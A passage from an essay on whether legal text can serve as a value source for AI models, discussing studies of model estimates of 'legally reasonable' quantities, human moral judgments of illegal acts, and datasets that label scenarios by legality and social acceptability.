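| Chance that a company found liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |

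Patel and colleagues interpret these differences as a lean towards government and, more tentatively, towards companies. They also found that the models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants.

Another possible explanation is that the models were repeating legal rules they had read, while the participants were giving their own opinions. Some of the numbers fit this explanation. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and California presumes that 24 hours' notice from a landlord is reasonable. Repeating such rules would have been fair here, because the instructions asked for a "legally reasonable" quantity. But the people surveyed thought a reasonable time for removal was about a ninth of what the statute allows, so a model that answers with the statutory period is treating what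 is legal as what people find acceptable.

### Treating "legal" as "acceptable"

People make a milder version of this mistake. In four experiments described in *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026), 1,053 people in Canada judged acts such as hunting deer or abandoning a shopping trolley in invented countries. They rated the same act as more wrong when told it was illegal, even if the person had broken the law by accident or the law came from a totalitarian government.

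In one experiment, some participants also read whether local residents approved of the act. Where local opinion and the law conflicted, the law's effect was no longer statistically significant. People seem to use legality as a clue to what the community thinks, and rely on it less when they already know. A model trained mainly on legal text would learn what is legal but often lack the knowledge of local opinion needed to correct that clue.

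Kolt and colleagues would answer that they propose law only as a lower bound, to be combined with other sources of values. That answer deals with the neighbour and with most of what Ellickson saw, because a model can follow the law and also advise a rancher to pay for the garden. Developers would need the other sources for that advice, and Delage and colleagues had the same need when none of their articles covered a request.

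Treating the law as a minimum standard works less well for laws that people ignore with general approval. An assistant that did this with New York's old ban on crossing against the light would have criticized most New Yorkers for an ordinary habit. Kolt and colleagues accept that some violations are excusable, but a model cannot learn which ones from the text of a ban.

Training can also lead a model to treat the legal minimum as the whole standard. GoldCoin produced no verdict on gossip like the neighbour's, and Context Reasoner's reinforcement learning rewarded a correct answer of "permitted" even when the disclosure was unkind. Neither method was meant to teach manners, but a developer who used such data to shape a general assistant would be training it to stop at the legal answer.

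A developer could avoid this by labelling each scenario twice, once for legality and once for what people in that place would think of it, as Social Chemistry 101 did on a large scale. Someone with legal training should supply the legal label. The neighbour's case would make a useful test. Suppose the neighbour, before saying anything, asks an assistant whether HIPAA forbids telling the people next door. "No" is correct about the law, but a good answer would add that the patient would probably be upset and suggest asking the patient first.
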